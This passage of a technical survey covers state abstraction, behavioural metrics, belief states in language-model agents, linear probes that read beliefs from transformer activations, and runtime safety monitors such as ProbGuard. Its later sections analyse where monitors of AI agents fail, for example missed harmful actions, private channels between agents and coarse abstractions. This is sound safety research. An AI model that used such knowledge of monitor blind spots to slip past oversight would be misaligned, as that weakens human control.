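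A popular variant called MICo has a different weakness. It avoids a computationally demanding step by comparing random next states of the two observations, so a state can have a positive distance from itself. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2023) explains that the encoder learns this distance minus the average of the two self-distances, and that the result can be smaller than the difference in value.

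The learned distance can be much smaller than the difference in value. Suppose two states give no immediate reward. The first leads to a permanent reward of 1 per step with probability 0.6, and the second with probability 0.5. Otherwise, no reward ever follows. With γ = 0.9, the states' values differ by 0.9, but the learned distance is only 0.09. Even with perfect training, an engineer who merged states based on this distance would underestimate the difference in value by a factor of ten. Castro, Kastner and colleagues restore a bound by adding a correction term.

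Researchers are still working on these problems. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) proposes a distance that does not fall to zero when rewards are sparse, and *PAMD* (2026) proposes one that adapts to the context but keeps enough fixed structure for stable training.

### How much the distances contribute

Developers of these methods usually combine the distance with other losses and report only total reward, so it is hard to tell what the distance contributes. Luo and colleagues tested five such methods, along with SAC and DeepMDP, on 370 combinations of simulated control tasks and distractions. The distractions included random numbers mixed with sensor readings, and photographs or videos behind the robot.

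They also measured directly how well an encoder ignores distractions. For each observation, let P be its average distance from observations with the same relevant state but different noise, and N its average distance from other observations in general. The denoising factor, (N − P)/(N + P), is 1 for an encoder that ignores noise completely and 0 for one that does not separate relevant differences from noise.

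The best methods overall, SimSR with sensor readings and RAP with images, both learn a distance. But DeepMDP and plain SAC were competitive, and DBC, the usual baseline, did worst. Much of the difference came from details of the network. The table gives average rewards, out of 1,000, on six of the sensor tasks. "Normalised" means the researchers added a standard step that rescales the encoder's vectors. SimSR already includes a similar step.

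| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP, normalised | DBC, normalised | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 929 | 995 | 944 | 1,000 |
| Turn an object, easy | 327 | 955 | 194 | 927 |
| Run on two legs | 348 | 776 | 343 | 761 |
| Run on four legs | 381 | 891 | 291 | 847 |
| Turn an object, hard | 168 | 926 | 96 | 885 |
| Hop | 31 | 195 | 6 | 234 |

DeepMDP with normalisation roughly matched SimSR without learning any distance. SimSR also uses a loss that trains its encoder to predict the next encoding, and it did much worse on noisy sensor tasks without this loss.

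Luo and colleagues isolated the effect of the distance by training a separate encoder on data from an SAC agent, so that the encoder could not affect the agent's behaviour. An encoder trained only on the distance loss ignored some noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its next encoding did. Training on both losses was generally no better than training on prediction alone. So a high score for a metric-based agent is weak evidence that its metric is accurate, or that the theorems about metrics explain its success.

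The study also found that grey video backgrounds, the usual test of robustness, were barely harder than plain ones for SAC and DeepMDP. Its results come from simulated robots in problems where each observation determines the state, so they may not apply to agents that need memory.

### Fewer abstract states and larger tasks

Despite these failures, merging more can help an agent cope with larger tasks than it trained on, and Mustakim and Lehnert give examples of this.

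In one experiment, an agent searched for a goal on an infinite grid. It never saw its position, only "warm" if its last move had brought it closer and "cold" if not. It started within three steps of the goal in training and up to 50 steps away in tests. The abstraction kept only the last few actions and observations. For each recent history possible in training, the researchers counted how often each action was best, and the agent then chose actions in proportion to these counts. If a recent history had no counts, the agent moved at random.

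The agent did best from distant starts when it remembered four steps. One or two steps were too few to work out the direction of the goal. With more than four, it made more mistakes again, almost entirely because it encountered recent histories that had never occurred in training. Near the goal, a long memory nearly identifies the agent's position on the grid, which is useless elsewhere, while a general direction is useful at any distance.

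In another example, a sign at the start shows whether the goal is to the left or right. An agent with three abstract states, one for each sign and one for the goal, acted optimally however far away the goal was. As the distance grew, an agent that used its full history soon did no better than chance, because it had never seen histories that long.

The bound for a new task adds the differences between the abstract models of the training and test tasks to the errors from merging. Mustakim and Lehnert also estimate how the bound depends on the number of abstract states, K. More states reduce the error from merging, but after T steps of training, the expected share of test visits to states never seen in training is

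(K − 1)/(T + K − 1)

With T = 1,000, this is about 0.01 for 11 states and 0.5 for 1,001. The best number therefore lies in between. The formula assumes that training and test visits follow unrelated random distributions, which is pessimistic for most pairs of similar tasks.

Weighting errors by how often they occur also permits very coarse models. Suppose an agent walks 100 steps to a goal, and its model merges all positions before the goal into one block, from which the agent has a 0.01 probability of reaching the goal at each step. The transition error is 0.02 for each of the first 99 steps and 1.98 for the last, so the average is only 0.04. This model is adequate for planning because the right action is the same throughout the block, but not for a monitor that has to warn of an arrival, because the predicted probability of arrival is still 0.01 one step beforehand.

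Mustakim and Lehnert chose these abstractions by hand and used the true positions to fill the table for the grid. The experiments show that a small abstraction can generalise to larger tasks, but how to find one by training remains an open problem.

### Language-model agents that keep a written belief

An agent built on a large language model usually receives its whole history as text before each action. This text grows with every step and fills with failed attempts and irrelevant details. In *PABU* (progress-aware belief update), Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) replace this history with a short text they call a belief state. It contains the user's request, the current stage of the task (such as "find the knife"), the actions already tried at this stage, the actions available now, the latest observation and a few saved ones.

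At each step, the language model decides in a single call whether to save the last observation, states the current stage and chooses an action. To train the model, Jiang and colleagues take successful runs and mark the essential actions, partly by rules and partly with a larger language model. They also label the stages and the observations worth saving. They then replace each inessential action with the next essential one, so the model learns to skip detours.

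The experiments used an eight-billion-parameter model in eight text environments from the AgentGym collection. ATLAS, the best earlier method trained for this collection, also trains on selected actions but keeps the full history.

| Environment | ATLAS | PABU |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| Crafting | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| Science experiments | 42.0% | 85.5% |
| Following instructions on a grid | 81.0% | 94.4% |
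| Maze | 48.0% | 68.0% |
| Word guessing | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Weather questions | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Film questions | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Reported total | 65.4% | 81.0% |

Jiang and colleagues report an overall gain of 23.9% relative to ATLAS, or 15.6 percentage points. The totals weight some environments more than others. If all eight counted equally, the average would rise from 62.2% to 69.7%, and most of the gain would come from the science experiments. Jiang and colleagues say the methods trained on the same runs, but they also describe generating runs for the science experiments from known solutions, so it is unclear whether that comparison is fair. PABU averaged 9.5 steps per task, compared with 13.0 for AgentEvol, another earlier method. GPT-4-Turbo completed 55.9% of the tasks, but it is an old model, so the experiment does not show whether today's strongest models would benefit from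 a shorter history.

A separate experiment on the household tasks, with a one-billion-parameter model, shows how much the written belief itself contributed:

| What the model receives | Actions it learns from | Success | Steps | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | All actions in successful runs | 48.5% | 14.5 | 1.67 million |
| Full history | Essential actions only | 80.5% | 11.9 | 1.39 million |
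| Full history | Inessential actions replaced | 84.5% | 8.2 | 1.02 million |
| Written belief | Inessential actions replaced | 90.0% | 8.1 | 0.50 million |

Better training actions account for 36 of the 41.5 points gained. The written belief adds the other 5.5 and halves the input, although the model writes about 70% more text.

An optimal policy that sees the full history does at least as well as any policy that sees only a summary, because it can ignore what it doesn't need. The written belief did better than the full history here because a trained model is not an optimal policy and may learn spurious patterns from irrelevant text. The theorems on value loss don't account for this benefit because they assume optimal use of the full history when comparing it with a summary.

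None of those theorems gives a bound for PABU, because nobody knows its ε or δ. PABU learns to write the next belief and choose an action, but it has no model of the rewards or of how the environment will respond, so it makes no predictions of either to check. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their belief state is not a probability estimate, but this alone would not rule out a bound, because an AIS can be any function of the history, including a text.

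Which text to save also depends on what it will be used for. Removing past observations did little harm in the household tasks but a lot in word guessing, where every earlier answer narrows down the solution. PABU learns to save what helps finish the task, so a monitor that read only this text could miss a harmful action unrelated to finishing it.

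## Probes for beliefs inside trained transformers

PABU outputs its belief as text that a monitor can read, but most language models produce no such summary. If such a model represents a belief in its activations, a monitor could try to read it from there.

Most language models are transformers, which read a sequence of symbols called tokens and predict the next one. At each position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier positions, then uses a small network called an MLP to process each position separately. A linear probe is a formula, fitted by regression, that estimates some quantity as a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream plus a constant. Researchers usually report its R² on data they didn't use for fitting. An R² of 1 means perfect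 estimates, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

### A known belief in a small transformer

To test a probe for beliefs, researchers need to know the correct belief. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, solved this by training small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions or rewards. One of these hidden Markov models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, it moves to each of the other two states with probability q. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability p, and otherwise one of the other two at random. The transformer received only the tokens and was trained only to predict the next one.

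Bayes' rule gives the exact belief after any sequence. With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token's update maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The next token's update does the same to that copy, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. They checked that the regression had not forced the data into the expected shape. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

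In Mess3, the belief and the next-token prediction determine each other, so probing cannot establish which of them the network stores. A second process, RRXOR, repeats two random bits followed by a third that shows whether they differ. Its observer can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's stored points matched distances between true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). A network benefits from distinguishing beliefs that give the same next-token prediction because the differences affect later predictions. No single layer contained the whole belief, so the probe had to read all the layers together. A monitor that read only the final layer would have missed part of it.

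A network need not keep distinctions that never affect a prediction. For example, a network trained to predict the machine's alarm can merge the two faults, and then the operator could not use any probe to find out which one the machine has.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule works in sequence, because each update starts from the previous belief. Attention instead adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), the researchers work out the closest thing to a belief that such a sum can produce:

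constrained belief = P(state now) + Σ over tokens so far [ P(state now | that token alone) − P(state now) ]

Each token makes its own correction, as if the observer had seen no other. For Mess3, the correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3q with each further step. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.15, repeating one token gives these probabilities for its matching state:

| Times the token has appeared in a row | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
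|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Many | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The constrained belief is overconfident here because it counts each repeated token as fresh evidence.

Piotrowski and colleagues tested the formula's predictions for trained networks on single-layer transformers. Attention to earlier tokens fell by the predicted factor at each step, almost regardless of which tokens they were. The vectors that attention added pointed in three directions, one for each token, as predicted. If q is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3q is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign. One attention head should not be enough in this case, because it can give only positive weights. As expected, a network with one head learned an incomplete belief and predicted less well, while a network with two heads matched the theory.

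After attention, the MLP transforms the constrained belief into one close to the exact belief, so a monitor's reading depends on where in the layer the probe is placed. The formula fits best when p is between 0.2 and 0.6. Piotrowski and colleagues studied only the Mess3 family, so the same mechanism may not explain beliefs in deeper networks or natural text.

### Separate beliefs about interacting agents

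A monitor may need to follow several agents that respond to one another. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, study an observer who sees every action of two such agents but not their memories. Let the agents' memories be u and v and their latest actions x and y. If the observer's beliefs about the two memories start out independent, the belief after another round is

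b′(u′, v′) ∝ [ Σ_u b(u) P(y, u′ | x, u) ] × [ Σ_v b(v) P(x′, v′ | y, v) ]

Each bracket involves only one agent's memory, because the observer already knows the actions that pass between the agents. The joint belief therefore remains a product of two separate beliefs. This factorization is exact, whereas Boyen and Koller's factored beliefs are usually an approximation that the designer imposes.

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of signals can be described as two agents in such a loop. A split into factors therefore always exists, but it saves space only if both agents need little memory. In their first experiment, the joint belief would need 11 numbers and the two separate beliefs would need only 5. The saving grows quickly with more agents. When five agents pass messages around a ring, the joint belief needs 59,048 numbers and the separate beliefs need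 40.

They trained four-layer transformers to predict the actions of such agents. With two agents, a linear probe recovered each agent's belief with an R² of at least 0.992. With three to five agents in a ring, the number of dimensions the network used was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs. A joint belief would have needed at least 2.5 times as many.

Training may account for only part of a high R². When the researchers reversed the order of the two agents, probes on the untrained network reached an R² of at least 0.83, and training raised it to at least 0.998. Each sequence had only eight steps, so even random weights probably preserved enough of the sequence for the regression to estimate the belief.

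To find out whether the network uses these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues edited them:

1. They fitted a linear map from the beliefs to the final residual stream.
2. They took one agent's belief from a different sequence and used the map to write it over the current one, leaving the other agent's belief alone.
3. They compared the network's next prediction with the exact prediction for this new pair of beliefs.

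The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited prediction and the exact one. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave predictions in between, which suggests the network had learned a general rule rather than memorised particular beliefs.

The method worked less well when one of the agents was a two-state source that gives a distinctive signal only when it resets. In three of four such cases, the edit closed between 69% and 90% of the gap. In the fourth, it moved the prediction further from the target. Ehrlich and colleagues have not found the cause.

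The successful edits show that the network uses these directions to predict the next token. They cannot show that it also uses them to compute its next belief, because they change the final layer, and nothing at later positions takes input from that layer.

### What a factored belief offers a monitor

A factored belief keeps full detail about each part of a system, while a hierarchy describes the whole system at several levels of detail. For two of the machines, a factored belief stores four probabilities per machine. A coarse level of a hierarchy might store only the probability that at least one of the two is faulty.

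A monitor for one agent could read only that agent's part. A monitor could also combine the parts to calculate a coarser risk, such as the chance that at least one machine is faulty. If the fault probabilities are 0.47 and 0.02, that chance is 1 − 0.53 × 0.98, or 0.48. The probability of a block is a sum of state probabilities, so a linear probe for the states also gives a linear probe for any block, even if the network doesn't store a hierarchy.

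This calculation assumes that the parts are independent given what the observer has seen. Two agents with a private channel would break that assumption. Ehrlich and colleagues tested a related case by hiding one agent's actions from the observer. The exact belief no longer split into two parts, and the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of its variation rose from 8 to about 22. Transformers trained on this data also used more dimensions, about 27 on average compared with 16, although they received less information.

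A network may also represent parts of a process separately when they are not independent. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on such processes still learn a factored representation first, and recover the lost information only gradually. A monitor that reads beliefs from such a network could underestimate the chance of a joint failure, as happened in the factory when the faults in two parts were treated as independent.

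### Tests on larger language models

All of these networks were trained on artificial sequences from a known source. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead prompted six existing open language models, the largest with nine billion parameters, with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model. The models received no further training, so they had to infer the process from the prompt as well as track the state of that process. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

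Across 40 hidden Markov models, probes on the last 5,000 letters reached an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at their best layer. With shuffled or random beliefs, R² was close to zero. For two of the four families of models, the probes recovered more about the belief than the true next-token probabilities could explain. The result was mixed for a third family, and for Mess3 the belief and the next-token probabilities cannot be told apart.

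Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief at the last ten positions. Edits in the final third of the layers moved the prediction close to what the new belief implied, but inserting a random belief did not. The edit also changes the next-token prediction contained in the belief, so this test cannot show that the model uses the rest of the belief. The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for other processes.

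Belief probes do less well on natural-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable with eight values slightly influenced each word. The values formed a ring, and at each token the variable moved to a neighbouring value with probability 0.05. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents, without labels for the variable.

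| | R² for the exact belief | Correct value most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Exact observer | 1 | 76% |
| Transformer trained on the ring | 0.49 | 58% |
| Transformer trained on random jumps | 0.41 | 52% |

The transformer in the last row was trained on documents in which the variable could jump to any other value, so it could not have learned the ring. It still did nearly as well on the ring documents. The probe therefore mostly found recognition of the eight influences on the text, and knowledge of how the variable moves added only 0.08 to R². Before the variable's first move in a document, when that knowledge is useless, the two transformers were indistinguishable, as the theory predicts.

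Someone monitoring a deployed model would have no planted variable to look for. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text, for groups of features whose activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. If such a group represents a belief, the position inside the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Levinson reports that five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, while none of three random groups did.

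Editing the model's activity gave weaker evidence. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36 for moving the text towards a chosen corner, overlapping with most real candidates. The highest score, 0.42, came from a group that seems to track whether the text is in the first, second or third person. But that group had passed the prediction test only near the corners, not in the interior, where a mixture of possibilities should matter most. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

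### When a probe finds more than the network uses

A probe can succeed even if the network never learned the quantity being probed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that told positive from negative film reviews with some success using the activations of a language model with random weights. The paper recommends repeating every analysis on a randomised copy of the network. By that standard, the 0.83 from the untrained network is a better baseline for Ehrlich and colleagues' probes than the near-zero score for shuffled beliefs.

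More flexible probes make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a stricter test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers map parts of the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, swap in values from another input, and check that the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. The paper proves that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any network passes this test for any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that the network itself solves the task, and that every layer preserves all the information in the input and can still lead to every possible output.

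In practice, such flexible maps reached 100% even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The task was to name the recipient in a sentence where one person gives something to another. Linear maps came close to 100% only on a fully trained model, so requiring the map to be linear made the test informative again. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

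The belief probes described here are all linear, so the strongest form of this objection does not apply to them. But a network does not have to store its belief linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without doing so. A monitor that uses only linear probes could miss that belief, but allowing probes of unlimited complexity could lead it to find a belief in any network that preserves its input.

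How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. A monitor that reports whether the machine is faulty can rely on any accurate reading, even one the network doesn't use, but a monitor that predicts what the network will do needs the belief that drives the network's output. An accurate reading can differ from the belief the network uses. In most of Balcells and colleagues' tests, a linear readout of a middle layer, trained on the true probabilities, predicted the next letter better than the model itself did. Ehrlich and colleagues found that probes sometimes pick up directions that mirror the belief but have little effect on the output.

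### From probe error to risk

As with a tracked belief, the error in any risk calculated from a probe's reading is at most d/2, where d is the sum of the absolute differences between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. One advantage of a probe is that an error in one reading doesn't carry over into the next. But calculating the limit requires d for the current history, which R² doesn't give because it is averaged over many histories.

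That average can hide the cases a monitor is meant to catch. Suppose a machine is new about half the time, worn about half the time and faulty once in a thousand steps, and the true belief always gives the actual state probability 1. A probe could be exactly right for new and worn machines but give every faulty one a 50% chance of being new and a 50% chance of being worn, so that it never assigns any probability to a fault. Its R², pooled over the three states, would still be 0.997, higher than the minimum of 0.992 that Ehrlich and colleagues report for their first pair of agents. None of these studies proves a bound on the error for a single history.

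Fitting a probe to exact beliefs also requires a known model of the source, and anyone who has that model can calculate the belief without a probe. An engineer without the model can fit the probe to the true states of past runs. Least-squares regression on those states estimates their probabilities, so with enough data it finds the same probe, provided the network stores the belief linearly. But the records must include enough failures, and someone must have found out the true state in each run. Inspecting a machine reveals its state, but there is no comparable inspection for an AI agent's intentions.

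## Tests of runtime monitors on AI agents

A monitor that can predict trouble from an agent's visible behavior doesn't need to know the agent's intentions. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes such a monitor, which learns from recorded runs how an agent's situation tends to develop and intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe becomes too low.

### From recorded runs to a risk estimate

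In one example, a household agent turns on the stove to prepare dinner and is then asked to fetch a package from the front porch. The safety rule is that it must not stay out of the kitchen for ten minutes while the stove is on. A designer turns this rule into three yes-or-no questions, called predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The three answers together are the abstract state, so there are at most eight states, and the designer removes any that are impossible.

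The method then counts how often the agent moved from each abstract state to each of the others in the recorded runs. The agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or 0.17. The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without actions or rewards. For household agents, Wang and colleagues add 1 to the count of every possible transition, so that none gets a probability of zero because it never occurred in the recordings. This makes rarely visited states look riskier. If the agent has visited a state ten times and four next states are possible, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/14, or 0.07.

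The probability q(s) of staying safe from state s for the rest of the run follows from the chain:

q(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s) q(s′)

It is 0 in an unsafe state and 1 once the task has ended safely. The table shows how this works with invented probabilities.

| State | What happens at the next step | Chance of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stove on, agent in the kitchen | stays 0.3, leaves 0.2, finishes and turns off the stove 0.5 | 0.91 |
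| Stove on, agent away for less than ten minutes | returns 0.3, stays away 0.6, reaches ten minutes 0.1 | 0.68 |

The monitor intervenes when this probability is below a threshold, so a higher threshold makes it stricter. With a threshold of 0.7, it would intervene as soon as the agent left the kitchen with the stove on. The monitor can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the risky transition, but the agent still chooses its own action.

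These three predicates put an agent that left ten seconds ago in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, so the monitor gives each a 0.68 chance of staying safe. The third predicate changes only after the agent has broken the rule. A designer could fix this by adding a clock to the abstract state, and Wang and colleagues do something similar for driving.

### Warnings in driving tests

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The results show that the method works on a complex controller, but not that it can predict the behaviour of a language-model agent.

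Many traffic laws require a response within a fixed time. For example, a car should start moving within ten seconds of the light turning green if nothing is in the way. The monitor starts a countdown when the light changes, cancels it if the car moves, and records a violation if time runs out. It combines the countdown with the car's abstract state, so a car with one second left gets a different risk estimate from one with nine seconds left.

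Wang and colleagues learned a model from 30 runs of each of seven scenarios that led to violations. They then measured how long before each violation the chance of staying safe first fell below the threshold. To count false alarms, they also tested the monitor on safe runs from six kinds of traffic situation.

| Rule in the scenario | Warning at threshold 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
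| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Stop for a red light, first scenario | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Stop for a red light, second scenario | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Stop for a red light, third scenario | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| Avoid a collision, first scenario | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Avoid a collision, second scenario | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
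| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| False alarms in safe scenarios | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The monitor gave a warning before every violation. But the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold that also flagged every safe scenario, so alarms at that setting did not distinguish unsafe scenarios from safe ones. At a threshold of 0.3, where there were no false alarms, four of the seven average warning times were longer than six seconds and three were shorter than one. The shortest, 0.01 seconds, is less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to compute its estimate.

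The first collision scenario, a difficult left turn, suggests why the false-alarm rate rises so quickly. The learned model gives a slow car a 0.47 chance of a collision when the road is clear and a 0.57 chance when a vehicle ahead has priority. The chances of staying safe are therefore 0.53 and 0.43, so a threshold of 0.7 flags both situations, 0.5 flags only the second, and 0.3 flags neither.

Wang and colleagues also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule, in units such as metres or metres per second. At the threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver at its strictest setting in two scenarios, at the same time in two and later in three. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so the comparison doesn't show which monitor is better.

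### Interventions in household tests

The household tests did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which controlled a simulated robot on tasks from the safety benchmark SafeAgentBench. Wang and colleagues again recorded 30 runs of each task, and this time they measured what happened when the monitor intervened.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Unsafe outcomes if the same share of tasks were stopped at random |
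|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.63% | 59.38% | |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 31.7% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 25.4% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 10.4% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 5.3% |
| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. Without a monitor, the two outcomes add to 100%, which suggests that every run either ended unsafely or completed its task. At a threshold of 0.9, halting left only 13% of runs with either outcome, so the monitor must have stopped about 87% of them. Stopping 87% of tasks at random before they began would have reduced unsafe outcomes to 5.3%. The monitor achieved about half that rate, but most of the fall from 40.63% to 2.60% came from letting few tasks finish.

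This result is unsurprising because, on average, tasks began with a 59% chance of ending safely. Even a monitor with perfect estimates would halt a typical task at the first step if its threshold were 0.7 or 0.9. High thresholds make more sense for agents that are usually safe.

Warnings worked better than halting. With warnings, the agent completed almost as many tasks as with halting at 0.3, and there were about half as many unsafe outcomes. However, the monitor learned its chain from runs without warnings, so its next estimate after a warning doesn't account for how the warning may have changed the agent's behavior.

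### What the sampling guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues use a theorem that gives the number of runs needed to learn a Markov chain for a given tolerance and confidence. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%, there must be enough recorded runs that the computed chance of staying safe has at least a 95% probability of being within 0.1 of the true chance.

With these settings, the guarantee requires 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models and 530 to about 100,000 for the household models. Wang and colleagues used 30, which they acknowledge is too few. They wanted to find out whether the monitor could be useful with a realistic amount of data.

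The lowest requirement, 185, is also the number of independent runs that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, gives for estimating a single probability. With 30 runs, the formula gives a tolerance of 0.25, so if the estimate is 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Small samples are especially weak evidence about rare failures. If none of 30 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

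The requirement depends on how strongly small errors in the transition probabilities affect the long-run result, and the effect is large for systems that tend to stay in one state. Suppose that at each step a car has a probability of 0.00001 of finishing its journey and the same probability of crashing, and otherwise stays in the same abstract state. Its chance of finishing safely is 0.5. If the model overestimates the probability of a crash at each step by just 0.00001, its estimate of that chance falls to 0.33.

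Apollo's abstract states are persistent. In the learned driving models, the chance of staying in the same state is above 99.9%, and the chance of moving to any particular other state is below 0.00001. Errors can grow by a factor of between ten million and a hundred million, compared with at most 481 in the household models. Persistence makes the model harder to learn, because the number of visits needed to each state grows with the square of this factor. It also lowers the mixing rate, so errors in a tracked belief fade more slowly.

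Adding 1 to every count makes the problem worse here, because in a state that the car has visited 10,000 times, it gives a transition that never occurred a probability of about 0.0001, which may be many times too high. Wang and colleagues therefore use the plain counts for driving. This reduces the requirement to 1,016 runs or fewer, but the guarantee then covers only the property that the monitor checks, and the model gives every transition missing from the recordings a probability of zero.

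Neither version of the guarantee covers a bad abstraction, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an operator runs the two-block machine until it becomes faulty, repairs it and starts again, while a monitor sees only the block. A new machine takes ten runs on average to become worn, and a worn one takes five to become faulty. Even with unlimited data, the estimated probability of moving from OK to FAULT in one run is therefore 1/15, or 0.067. This is the correct average, but it is too high for a machine that has just been repaired and too low for one that is certainly worn.

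### Monitors that infer a hidden state

ProbGuard assumes the monitor can observe the abstract state. If a camera sometimes mistakes a lit stove for an unlit one, the monitor needs a belief over the hidden states. In 2011, Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues introduced runtime verification with state estimation for a related problem, checking a running program without recording every event. Their monitor used a hidden Markov model to fill in the gaps and estimate the probability that the program had obeyed a rule.

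*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) extends this approach to systems in which some choices have no known probabilities. In the paper's example, a plane is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The plane's sensor reports the vehicle's position with known error rates, but the probability that the driver will cross is unknown. The monitor therefore computes the highest risk that any behaviour of the driver could produce, given the readings so far.

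For a fixed behaviour, the risk is again an average over the belief. But different behaviours lead to different beliefs, so the monitor has to track a set of them. It only needs the corners of this set, because the highest average always occurs at a corner. But Junges and colleagues construct systems with 2n + 1 states and 2ⁿ corners, so 41 states can produce more than a million corners. They also prove that a monitor may not be able to safely drop any corner, because later readings could make any of them the most dangerous.

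Rounding small probabilities down to zero doesn't solve the problem either. If the next reading is possible only from a state whose probability was rounded to zero, the monitor's model implies that the reading was impossible. Junges and colleagues conclude that the error in the risk then has no upper limit.

Their alternative avoids tracking beliefs:

1. It makes one copy of the model for each reading received so far.
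2. Any path that disagrees with a reading goes back to the start, so only paths that agree with all the readings reach the end.
3. At the end, each path reaches a "failure" mark with a probability equal to the risk of its final state.
4. A standard algorithm finds the highest probability of reaching that mark.

Sending paths that contradict the readings back to the start has the same effect as dividing by the probability of the readings in Bayes' rule. Computing time is polynomial in the size of the model and the number of readings, but memory use grows as readings accumulate.

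In the tests, belief tracking's performance depended less on the total number of states than on how many were consistent with the readings. It succeeded on all 50 test sequences of 100 readings in a model with 377,101 states, usually taking about 0.01 seconds per reading. In a model with 2,161 states, where a robot could see another robot only at close range, belief tracking stayed within the limit of one second per reading on just one sequence, while the alternative method succeeded on all 50.

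### Learning and checking the monitor

All of this requires a correct model. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn one from simulated runs in which the hidden state is visible. They keep a range of probabilities for each transition instead of a single estimate, and the range narrows as data accumulate. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with these ranges. If a state rarely occurs in the simulations, its ranges stay wide, so the monitor's risk estimates for that state are cautious.

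Tests on several simulated systems, including the plane and the two robots, compared this method with plain counting. In one of the robot tests, the monitor based on plain counts underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, usually by a small amount. The monitor with ranges almost never underestimated it. Another test used a system built with dangerous states that simulations very rarely reach, and the plain monitor sometimes gave a low risk to a very dangerous situation. On the largest systems, every method was far from the exact answer.

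Skurka and colleagues prove that the learned monitor converges to the best possible one if the learner has the right states. In several tests, they removed some of the variables, which merges states, so the guarantee no longer holds. In a version of the game snakes and ladders, the monitor with ranges then underestimated the risk for a significant number of sequences. The ranges protect against having too little data, but not against the coarse-filter error that merged states can cause.

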